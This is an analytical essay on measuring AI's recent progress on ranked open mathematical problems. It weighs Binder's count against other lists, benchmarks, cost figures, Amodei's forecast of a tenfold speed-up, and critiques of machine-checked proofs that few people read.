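Both methods show progress on a large share of the important problems. The October release alone included progress on 18% of ProofAtlas's top 500. Even if only 63% of those 90 results were full solutions, as in the release as a whole, solutions to about 57 problems, or 11% of the list, were published in one day. Historically, people solved about 1% of Binder's list a year. It would be useful to know how many of Binder's 95 problems are among ProofAtlas's 500, because a high overlap would make me-too errors in either ranking much less of a worry.

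### A list drawn up after the event

Binder published his ranking in December 2026, after AI had solved the problems on it. Hindsight could distort the ranking in two ways, and both would make AI look faster than it is.

One concern is that a person or a model is more likely to name a recently solved conjecture, such as one that made headlines in October, than an equally important one that is still open. Ranking by mentions partly guards against this, because a problem needs years of papers to rank highly and news stories don't count. But a problem near rank 300 may be on the list because somebody thought to look it up.

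The other concerns forgotten solutions. Mathematicians often rename a conjecture once someone proves it, as when the Bieberbach conjecture became de Branges's theorem. Somebody who starts from today's lists of open problems could miss many questions that people settled in the 1970s, and so underestimate the rate at which people solved problems then.

Binder's chart gives some evidence against this second worry. Fewer than 32 of the 54 earlier solutions in the top 100 came after 1991, so at least 23 came between 1975 and 1991. That is at least 1.35 a year, compared with at most 0.91 a year afterwards, whereas one would expect the early years to look slower if he had overlooked many old solutions. Even if Binder had missed half of the earlier solutions, the recent pace over the whole list would still be about 26 times the old one, instead of about 52 times.

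A fixed starting date reduces the effect of hindsight. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, collects problems from 35 areas of theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, including those publicly solved since then. They too chose the problems knowing which had been solved, but they are less likely to mistake an old solution for a new one because they record the earliest public date they found for each solution.

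They also give each problem a probability that a public solution exists, rather than deciding whether it is solved. They label a problem likely open below 10%, likely solved above 90%, and uncertain in between. Adding these probabilities gives an expected number of solutions. Three problems at 95%, 50% and 5% give 1.5, whereas someone who accepts every claim might count three and someone very strict might count none. Binder's 95 would be easier to interpret with a similar column of probabilities, since a result like the Riemann hypothesis, which several independent checkers have accepted, now counts the same as a long paper that perhaps five people have read.

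### One proof, several problems

Open problems are often connected, so one proof can solve several. The October theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 also covers Dirichlet L-functions, and Leech and colleagues point out that it also excludes Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had troubled number theorists for most of a century. Ruling them out would have been a major result by itself. The full Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast the zeta function can grow along the line with real part ½. If a list had separate entries for all of these, two pieces of work would count as several solutions.

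The Jacobian conjecture is a less obvious case. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three variables, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians have long known that the Jacobian conjecture for any number of variables follows from the same case of a conjecture named after Jacques Dixmier, which concerns an algebra built from multiplying by a variable and differentiating. Since the Jacobian conjecture is false for three variables, Dixmier's must be too. But the counterexample doesn't settle the Jacobian conjecture for two variables, or Dixmier's original question, which was about one. It can therefore count as one solution, two, or one and a half.

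ProofAtlas gives a related problem its own rank if it has enough independent interest. It groups closely related problems into families and checks how the ranking would look with only the highest-ranked member of each, but it doesn't penalise large families or limit their number. For instance, five entries belong to a family about separating classes of computational difficulty. Binder could run the same check on his 95 by counting each family once.

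He would have to do it for the earlier years too, because people's proofs also solve several problems at a time. In a single paper in 1983, Gerd Faltings proved the Mordell conjecture, the Shafarevich conjecture and an important case of the Tate conjecture. Double-counting raises both rates, and it exaggerates the speed-up only if AI's solutions overlap more than people's do. They quite possibly do, since OpenAI's model worked on thousands of problems at once and some of its papers rely on others. Mistakes may come in groups for the same reason.

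### Almost solved

Partial solutions are harder to count, because the counter has to decide how much of a solution is enough. One example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium problem about elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Some of these curves have only finitely many solutions in fractions, while others have infinitely many, which can be built from a few basic solutions. The number of basic solutions needed is the curve's rank. The conjecture predicts the rank from the behaviour of a function attached to the curve, and it also predicts a more detailed formula.

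Replacing y² with dy², where d is a whole number, gives another curve, called a quadratic twist of the first. According to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the October release, two of the results together prove the full formula for almost all the twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions keeps shrinking as d grows, though there may be infinitely many of them. One of the results also proves Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture that the average rank of a curve's twists is ½. Neither result had a Lean proof when the survey came out.

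If the paper is right, Goldfeld's conjecture would therefore count as solved. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would not, although few number theorists would have expected to see so much of it proved in their lifetimes. The result counts as one solution, or two if partial solutions are included. Counting only full solutions is clearer, but it gives this result no more credit than a full proof of a modest conjecture.

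Counting partial solutions would make the tally useless, because nearly half the list would count as solved even before considering AI's work. In ProofAtlas's October edition, 243 of the 500 problems are listed as "open" with some cases solved, mostly by people.

If Binder counted partial solutions as well as full ones, in the same proportions as the October release, about 60 of his 95 would be full. The pace would still be more than 30 times the old one if only those counted. This is close to a worst case, since he describes the problems as resolved, and the solutions to the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture are full on any reasonable reading.

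### Choosing what to attempt and announce

AI companies decide which problems their models work on and which results the public hears about. In August Adamczewski and Bloom listed the resulting weaknesses in the evidence, taking four from a lecture by Terence Tao at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. It is also unclear how much of a solution the model had already seen in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call a list of announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and add that nobody systematically tests different models on the same problems.

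The share of problems solved by AI is calculated from all the important problems on Binder's list, not just those AI attempted. If a company tried a listed problem and kept quiet about failing, that problem is still among the 205 open ones, so hidden failures can't inflate the share, though hidden successes would make it too low. Binder's table would look the same whether AI had tried 100 of the problems or all 300, as long as it solved the same 88.

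Success rates per attempt vary widely with the choice of problems and the amount of computing used on each. OpenAI's rate for October was about 9%, while Leech and colleagues give 45% for an earlier announcement. Neither rate can be inferred from Binder's 32%, and that figure is not an estimate of the chance that a model will solve the next important problem someone gives it.

A fixed list doesn't remove every selection effect. Companies want famous results, and in September OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. If the problems mathematicians write about most also get the most computing, progress on a list of those problems will be faster than progress in mathematics generally. Binder allows for this in the top ten. It seems less important further down, since the solved share is about the same at rank 250 as at rank 50, and a problem at rank 250 is hardly known outside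 its field. People have also preferred famous problems throughout the period since 1975.

Binder counts a problem solved from one prompt the same as a problem solved after months of expert guidance, and distinguishes them only by the colour of the dot. This is fine for measuring how fast mathematics is moving, but readers would need to see the red and purple dots separately to judge what AI can do by itself.

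### Other ways to keep score

Adamczewski and Bloom tested that narrower question with their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which gives every model the same problems, the same budget and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four AI systems solved none. The contrast with Binder's 32% is smaller than it looks, because his figure pools all models, budgets and kinds of help over six months, including results from internal models that came after the test. A company can also spend $2,000 or several million on a problem and try again.

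Epoch AI, the research group that Adamczewski works for, has a second benchmark of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which tests models on unsolved questions from mathematical research. Benchmarks show when a particular model first becomes able to solve a problem, but they contain few problems because someone has to choose each one and prepare a way to check the answer.

At the other extreme, Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites anyone with an AI agent to attack them. They range from the Millennium problems to conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of sequences of whole numbers. A solution counts if it passes a proof checker, although only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, have been stated in Lean so far. The site also has a public "graveyard" of every failed attempt that agents have handed back, with the reasons.

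| List | Problems | Who or what selects them | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 300 | mentions in titles and abstracts | a solution, including some alleged proofs |
| ProofAtlas | 500 | judgments by language models | a status with notes and sources |
| Koucký and Rozhoň | problems from 35 areas of computer science | two researchers | a probability from 0 to 100% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 | one mathematician | a Lean proof for at most $300 |
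| Left to Solve | 57,410 | any conjecture its makers could state exactly | a proof that the checker accepts |

Techno | Phil | oSoph reports that agents on Left to Solve settled two thousand of the smaller problems within a few weeks. That is more than 20 times Binder's total, in less time, but it doesn't make the results 20 times as important, since a conjecture about one sequence may interest only a few people. Any count needs some way to judge which problems matter. Binder's mentions are a crude measure, but hard to manipulate after the fact.

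These totals don't show how evenly AI's progress is spread across subjects, and Binder breaks his results down by rank, not by subject. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt discusses the prospect that models will be strong in some parts of mathematics and weak in others. The October release gives a hint of this. By 机器之心's count, only 31 of its 372 groups of results (8%) are in number theory, while number theory and its geometric relatives make up 117 of ProofAtlas's top 500 (23%). But the two sources may define number theory differently, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 4,000 problems were in number theory, so it may have tried few of them or tried many and failed.

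## Turning solved problems into years of research

Binder converts his count into time by asking how long people would have needed to solve as many problems without AI. The calculation is one division:

equivalent research years = problems solved with AI ÷ baseline rate.

The baseline rate is the number of listed problems that people solved per year before AI contributed. They solved 177 in the 51 calendar years from 1975 through 2025, or about 3.47 a year. AI systems and people working with them have solved 88 since May 2026. At the baseline rate, 88 solutions would take about 25.4 years (88 ÷ 3.47), from May 2026 to the autumn of 2051.

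Binder writes that solving almost a third of the top 300 "represents over 25 years of normal progress". He is counting all 95 solutions, which amount to 27 years. Excluding the seven that people found without AI still leaves 25, so the figure that Techno | Phil | oSoph repeats is right either way. The percentages in Binder's table imply a period of about 0.53 years, which makes the speed-up about 48, or 50 if the figures are rounded to 25 years of progress in half a year.

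The 25-year figure is the time people would need to solve any 88 problems from the list. Solving these particular 88 would take much longer. At the baseline rate, each of the 300 problems has about a 1.16% chance of being solved in a given year, so the average wait for each is 86 years. Solving half of the 88 would take about 60 years, and solving all of them would take more than 400 on average. The 25-year figure is the right one for comparing speeds, because it doesn't matter which problems make up the total. But somebody who wanted the answer to one specific question has probably been spared a wait of more than 25 years.

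The straight line also assumes that the list doesn't shrink as people solve problems. If they started with a fixed list of 300 and solved 1.16% of the remaining problems each year, solving 88 would take 30 years instead of 25. Binder draws up a new ranking for every year, so a straight line suits his data better.

### How much depends on the baseline

Because the calculation is a division, any error in the baseline rate carries over in full. Halving the rate doubles the answer.

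| Baseline rate | Problems a year | Equivalent research years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the counted rate | 1.7 | 51 | 96 |
| As counted | 3.5 | 25 | 48 |
| Double | 6.9 | 13 | 24 |
| Five times | 17.4 | 5 | 10 |

To bring the speed-up down to 10, Binder would have to have missed four out of every five problems that people solved.

A small count gives an uncertain rate even if it is perfectly accurate, since luck affects how many solutions arrive in any period. If old solutions arrive at random, their number is reasonably compatible with a range of underlying rates. The last column below gives the resulting 95% range. These figures include all 95 recent solutions because Binder's table doesn't separate out the seven by rank.

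| Ranks | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Equivalent years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 51 | 22–157 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 11–43 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 30 | 22–42 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 26 | 22–31 |
| All 300 | 177 | 95 | 27 | 24–32 |

The most striking number in Binder's table, a speed-up of 96 for the top ten, is therefore the least reliable, because it compares only five solutions with five others. The figure for the whole list is fairly precise if chance is the only source of error, but the ranges don't account for solutions that come in clusters or for bias in which problems the list leaves out.

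The second of these is an old difficulty. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures that people remember as a stand-in for all conjectures, and it warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. That would make the old rate look too high and AI's speed-up too low. Conjectures that lose their names once they become theorems have the opposite effect. AI Impacts also suspects that especially hard problems are more memorable, which would make the old rate too low for problems in general. Counting mentions in abstracts relies less on memory but doesn't remove the problem.

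### Have people kept a steady pace?

Judging by the top 100 problems, people's pace seems to have slowed during the half-century, which a single baseline rate doesn't reflect. People solved at least 1.35 of these problems a year up to 1991 and at most 0.91 a year afterwards. The 32 solved since May would equal at most 24 years of research at the earlier pace and at least 35 at the later one. The later pace seems a better guide to what people would have done in the late 2020s, and using it makes AI's contribution look larger.

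The seven problems that people solved alone since May point in the opposite direction. Seven in 0.53 years is 13 a year, almost four times the baseline. If mathematicians can now solve that many unaided, the 88 represent less than seven years of work and the speed-up is only about 13. This is the most damaging alternative baseline available, but it rests on only seven solutions. The same kind of calculation as before gives a range of 5 to 27 solutions a year, or 3 to 16 equivalent years. This baseline also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the seven solutions, although a mathematician working in October 2026 could build on theorems that a model had proved in August.

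### Are the problems comparable?

The formula gives every problem the same weight. Mathematicians who contributed to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the benchmark of unsolved research questions, guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would have to work full time for a 50% chance of success. The lowest answer was one to four weeks, and the highest was three to ten years. Their estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. If problems in one hand-picked set can differ in difficulty by a factor of a hundred, those on Binder's list surely differ at least as much.

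The 177 problems that people solved varied in difficulty, as AI's did, so the variation alone doesn't bias the comparison. But the estimate of 25 years is too high if AI's problems were easier on average. If they would have taken people half as much work on average as the problems people used to solve, the 25 years would shrink to about 13, just as if the baseline had doubled.

There is some reason to expect the reverse. In an ordinary year people solve three or four of the roughly 300 listed problems, presumably those that the latest methods have brought within reach. Solving 88 at once means also solving many harder ones that people would normally have left until someone had new ideas. This argument isn't decisive, because models and people may find different problems easy. A problem can also stay open simply because the few experts who could solve it were busy, though that doesn't apply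 to the Riemann hypothesis, which had plenty of attention.

A problem's importance differs from its difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts its problems into tiers of significance with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians. Binder's formula could use similar weights, dividing the total weight of the problems AI solved by the total weight of those people used to solve each year. Weighting by rank would change the result little because the solved share is nearly the same at every rank, though it would give more influence to the unreliable top ten.

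### A second unit: one researcher's time

Binder also estimates how much work a person would have put into each successful solution. His rough lower bound is the effort behind one research paper, which he puts at 0.37 years, or about four and a half months of full-time research. He acknowledges that many famous problems took far longer. Fermat's Last Theorem took Andrew Wiles seven years, and the Poincaré conjecture took Perelman about as long. But someone with the right inspiration can find a counterexample quickly.

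At 0.37 years each, the 88 solutions represent about 33 years of one person's work. The 25 years from the straight line are years of work by the entire profession, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If 10,000 mathematicians did research worldwide (an invented round number), 25 years would be 250,000 person-years. Most of the gap comes from failed attempts and work on everything that isn't on the list.

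Expressing the result in money, as Techno | Phil | oSoph suggests, requires care. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, 33 person-years cost $3.3 million, while 25 years of the invented profession cost $25 billion. The lower figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and the higher one assigns the cost of all mathematics to a few dozen problems, although mathematicians also produced other work.

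Binder's figures for what the AI companies spent are more concrete. He counts only the computing that went into a problem, not the billions spent on training the models, which he thinks the companies would have spent anyway for coding and other commercial work. He measures computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.

| Work | Problems with data | Average FLOP | Range of FLOP | Average cost |
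|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.0 × 10²¹ | $940 |
| Navier–Stokes, finding a solution | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | – | $2.7 million |

All three costs work out to about $4 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, the cheapest of the nine solutions cost under $7 and the most expensive about $330. On average, putting a proof into Lean cost over eight times as much as finding one, although the averages come from different sets of problems. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain because the companies don't release the data he would need. His $110 is at the bottom of the range that Leech and colleagues gave for the October release.

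In an earlier post, Binder found that an AI system that can do a task typically uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each second a person would need. The figure for mathematics is close to that. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the 0.37 years a person would need for the average problem is 2.7 million seconds, so the average solution used about 10¹³ FLOP per second of human work, three times the usual figure. If the average problem would have taken a person 15 months instead of four and a half, the figures would match.

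The $110 figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For the October release, OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result costs about $1,200, nearly 11 times as much. A researcher paid for 0.37 years at $100,000 a year would still cost about 30 times more, and might also fail. The Navier–Stokes solution cost $2.7 million, enough to pay a mathematician for 27 years at the same salary. That money mainly bought speed, and a solution that no mathematician had managed in a career.

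### The "Dario line"

Binder compares his result with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. Binder's chart shows the forecast as a dashed blue "Dario line" and actual progress in mathematics over the past six months as a dashed red line, which is about five times as steep.

The forecast, however, was about biology and medicine. Amodei made it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described what powerful AI might do for the world if all went well. As Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes it, AI would compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over those decades. Amodei called this the "compressed 21st century". Techno | Phil | oSoph presents it as a forecast about research in general, made a few months ago, and then gets the arithmetic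 wrong by saying that 5 to 10 years of normal progress now takes two. At Binder's pace, that much progress would take five to eleven weeks, and the original 50 to 100 years would take one or two years.

Amodei arrived at his factor by asking what limits research when intelligence is plentiful. His list includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. Nearly all of these slow biology. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals can take months, and trials on people often take years. He still expected a large gain, because he thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many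 could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He argued that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate or more.

Mathematicians don't need cell cultures or patients, so by Amodei's reasoning mathematics should speed up more than biology. His theory therefore roughly predicts that mathematics would beat the line, and the fact that it did is little evidence about whether medicine will reach a factor of 10. He also thought most of the major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at the same time. This part of his argument applies to mathematics too, and OpenAI's work on thousands of open problems at once was an extreme case of it.

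The starting dates differ as well. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One of his examples of what it could do is prove unsolved theorems. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Binder's red line begins in May 2026, whether or not that month's models met the rest of Amodei's definition.

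Amodei was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", according to *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader's annotated selection of quotations. The reader agreed completely, adding that AI would not go "from 0 to 100 overnight". A year at Binder's pace would bring about 48 years of progress on the listed problems, roughly half the 100 years that Amodei doubted.

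### Can the pace last?

A speed measured over half a year may not hold for a decade. Binder's two dashed lines cover very different periods, because Amodei was forecasting an average over 5 to 10 years.

Mathematics is still comfortably ahead of the Dario line. At ten times the normal speed, 25 years of progress takes two and a half years, so even if nobody solved another listed problem after November 2026, the total would stay above the line until late 2028. To reach 50 years' worth by May 2031, the lower end of the forecast, AI and people together would need about 80 more solutions in four and a half years, or 18 a year. They have recently been solving 180 a year.

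The main reason to expect a slowdown is that the models started with a backlog of open problems that had built up over decades. They may have already solved the third they were suited to solving, leaving 205 that they aren't. If so, progress would match Binder's data for six months and then flatten out.

Events within the six months count somewhat against this. In early October the models had only partial results on the Riemann hypothesis and on the difficulty of computing the permanent, but both questions were settled within seven weeks. Newer models, or more patient use of them, made it possible to solve the harder part of each problem soon after the easier part. How hard the leftover problems are therefore depends on the model and the effort spent, and both model ability and effort have been increasing.

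The two possibilities imply different numbers of solved problems by the middle of 2027. If AI and people keep solving problems at the same proportional rate, they should solve about 65 of the remaining 205 by then. At the old baseline rate, they would solve about two. A number in between would show how much of the burst was backlog.

Binder's yearly rankings also depend on mathematicians continuing to pose new problems and write about them. If they stopped, a high solution rate would eventually use up the list, and a low count in a later year would mean only that there was little left to solve. Binder recalls that invariant theory, the study of quantities that stay the same when coordinates change, became moribund once David Hilbert had solved its interesting problems, and he wonders whether something similar could happen to mathematics as a whole.

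Mathematicians have imagined such a stall in more detail. In *The End of Mathematics*, presented in August at a meeting hosted by OpenAI, Litt (2026) described a scenario in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics but progress still stalls. He said it was not a prediction, and he expects mathematicians to adapt. *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, describes a "dark age" in which scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent research by people declines. Neither scenario is evidence that the pace will drop, but both begin with a surge in output, so a steep red line can't rule them out.

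### Fast proofs and slow research

Individual mathematicians report much smaller gains than a factor of 50. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated on 27 October that current AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in a few minutes what would have taken them hours. They attribute this to AI being good at some steps of doing mathematics and still "pretty bad" at others. The steps include thinking of theorems worth proving, trying to prove them, writing things down and reorganising the result until it is clear.

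Dynomight compares this to a trip from a flat in London to a friend's place in Rome. Suppose the flight takes two and a half hours and everything else, such as getting to the airport and waiting at the gate, takes three and a half. A plane ten times as fast cuts the flight to 15 minutes, but it only cuts the whole trip from six hours to three and three quarters. That makes the trip 1.6 times as fast, and even an instant flight would only make it 1.7 times as fast.

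Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero, leaving only the first, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Dynomight's factor of 1.5 fits a researcher who used to spend about a third of the time on tasks that AI now does almost instantly. If such tasks took 34 of every 100 hours, a speed-up of 50 would cut them to 41 minutes and leave the other 66 hours unchanged.

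| Share of the work that becomes 50 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 34% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 92% | 10 |
| 100% | 50 |

To speed up mathematical research as a whole by Amodei's factor of 10, AI would therefore have to speed up about 92% of it as much as it has sped up solving listed problems. Amodei makes the same point with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes.

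This is consistent with Binder's result. When a model finds a proof from a single prompt, the people involved only have to pick an existing problem and publish the answer, so no slow human step holds it up. Binder's 25 years measure how fast that kind of result arrives, and dynomight's 50% measures how much more one person gets done while still choosing the questions and following the argument. The 25 years would describe progress in mathematics as a whole only if posing questions, building theories and absorbing proofs had also sped up fiftyfold, and nothing in Binder's count suggests that they did.

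AI research shows a similar gap between gains on single tasks and overall progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Even this small factor led them to bring their forecasts forward.

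The 50% also applies to somebody who mostly works the old way and has automated parts of it, and dynomight doubts that this will last. They write that if batteries fell to 1% of their present cost, people would find new uses for them and rebuild the energy system around them. Likewise, if proofs became much easier to get, mathematicians might test a dozen versions of a conjecture before choosing one, which would speed up the choosing as well as the proving. Dynomight thinks understanding is harder to remove, because it is surely part of doing mathematics, and it limits how fast a person can go however good the AI becomes. They think that limit is still far away, and that research could go a lot faster with a human still involved.

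## What a solved problem is worth if few people understand the proof

Binder writes that nothing in the history of science resembles what mathematicians have just gone through. His closest comparison is with professional Go players after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one. The defeat bruised egos, he writes, but people can keep competing against each other at Go however strong the machines become. In mathematics, results accumulate, and nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a model has already proved.

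On this view, every solution uses up a resource that mathematicians need. Henry Wilton, in the responses that Proofs and Prompts collected in October, says mathematicians built up their stock of open problems over decades or even centuries. These problems give them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Xiaolei Wu read the group theory section of OpenAI's list and found that it included almost all the major open problems in the field. But mathematicians also benefit from accumulated results more than Go players do, since anyone can build on a theorem, whoever proved it.

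### How far the comparison with Go holds

Binder's contrast is a little too sharp, because knowledge of Go accumulates too. Move 37 of the second game surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo's engineers put the chance that a person would have played it at 1 in 10,000 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Professionals have since adopted openings from such programs. And the chance to keep competing did not console Lee, who retired in 2019, saying that nobody could defeat AI.

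Mathematicians also compete for jobs and prizes. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping. Gallagher wants mathematicians to stop racing to publish and to give as much credit for ideas, rewriting and explanation as for finishing a proof. A ban on AI would be harder to enforce in mathematics than in Go, because a hiring committee can't tell which lemma came from a model, while a Go tournament can keep computers out of the playing hall. One reader replied that comparing mathematics to a sport is unlikely to protect its funding, since marathon running is a hobby for most people.

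Money may be the bigger difference. Go professionals can earn a living because people want to watch humans play. Mathematicians could still prove theorems for pleasure, but Hampshire points out in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026) that their employers pay for results. Hampshire, who is starting a career, expects to be left with "some time for math in the evenings".

The comparison fits the machines better than it fits the people. Dean describes Go as a game with exactly known rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. It is difficult because the search is so large: about 250 possible moves at each of about 150 turns give roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. AlphaGo first learned to imitate 30 million moves by strong human players. It then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game it was adjusted to make the winner's moves more likely and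 the loser's less likely.

Proving a given statement is fairly like playing Go, because Lean gives a model a similar signal when it accepts or rejects a proof. No comparable signal exists for choosing a statement worth proving, or for whether anyone learned something from the proof.

### Specification, regress and utility

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, both computer scientists, think that a count of machine proofs measures the wrong thing. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked the idea that mechanical proofs of correctness could make computer programs reliable. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it, and that mechanical verifications never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. As *Verification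 abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarises the argument, mechanical checking can work perfectly well without being what makes mathematics trustworthy.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this to the October release, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". Proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but people still need time to read them. DeMillo and Lipton make three objections, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

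Specification is the problem of whether the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Their example is Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Euler assumed a solid without holes or cavities but had no way to state this, and mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples to find the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to contain similar gaps.

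This is a fair warning about new or complicated definitions. But Lean would have required Euler to define a solid, and no proof could have passed if his definition had included the picture frame. DeMillo and Lipton go much too far when they write that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, since Lean has accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

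Regress is the problem of who checks the checker. Anyone who relies on Lean also relies on its core program, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that compile the code can be corrupt. Their more recent example is an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, according to which every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof in the summer of 2026, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too.

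One such error could make a whole shared library of proofs unreliable. Suppose the library contains proofs of both a statement P and its negation. Since P is proved, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q, and since P is also disproved, Q must be true. Anyone could then prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. DeMillo and Lipton call this danger a "Single Point of Collapse", and they think it grows as people read a smaller share of the proofs.

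The danger is real but smaller than they suggest. They are wrong to include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust, because Lean checks each step regardless of where it came from. The proofs OpenAI withdrew in October are not evidence against checkers, since none had been through one. The social process has its own failures, such as the several published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, which was false. Many people examine the thousands of lines in a checker's core, while a specialist paper may get two referees. Still, people found the summer's bugs and decided how to fix them, so the reliability of Lean does depend on a social process, though one that examines a single program instead of every proof.

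DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is useful because other people learn its techniques and apply them elsewhere. An unreadable proof conveys only whether it has been verified, and they put its usefulness at "effectively zero". Their objection would hold even if every definition were right and every checker perfect.

The Riemann proof is a counterexample. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, on this assumption, the test never needs to try more than about 2(ln n)² values for a number n. For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 values. The November proof covers these functions, so Miller's test now has a guarantee that people can rely on without reading the proof.

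DeMillo and Lipton partly anticipate this. They write that nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if" from conditional theorems, and that a good conditional result is worth having either way. Still, the one bit alone brings a practical gain here, though a small one, because random versions of the test already make errors extremely unlikely and a slower method has given certainty since 2002.

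They also propose a practical test. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for its meetings, so a company with an important result could send someone to present it and answer the audience's questions. Levent Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the Riemann argument, so he might well fail. His failure would not make the theorem false, so the test measures understanding rather than correctness. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the September Navier–Stokes proof, separates the two more carefully. According to the essay, a Lean certificate settles whether a statement is true, but the statement is not "yet mathematics" until mathematicians accept it. The essay cites the *Annals of Mathematics* rule for computer-assisted proofs, under which people referee the human part in the usual way and an interested reader must be able to check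 what the code does.

### Theorems as a by-product

Bessis draws on his own career to argue that solved problems are a poor measure of a mathematician's contribution. He ranks a theorem from an unsubmitted preprint as his second-best result, although it was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians later built on those definitions in a 700-page book. He also used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing, though he calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

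Binder's method would count the conjecture, if it ranked highly enough, but miss the definitions. This probably didn't matter much for most of the past half-century, because people usually had to develop new concepts to solve a famous problem, so the number of solutions roughly tracked the growth of understanding. That is no longer true if a model finds proofs nobody can follow. The old and new solutions count equally as answers, but the factor of 50 between their rates doesn't imply a factor of 50 in understanding. Bessis acknowledges that research isn't always like his example, and one career isn't enough evidence to tell how often concepts come first.

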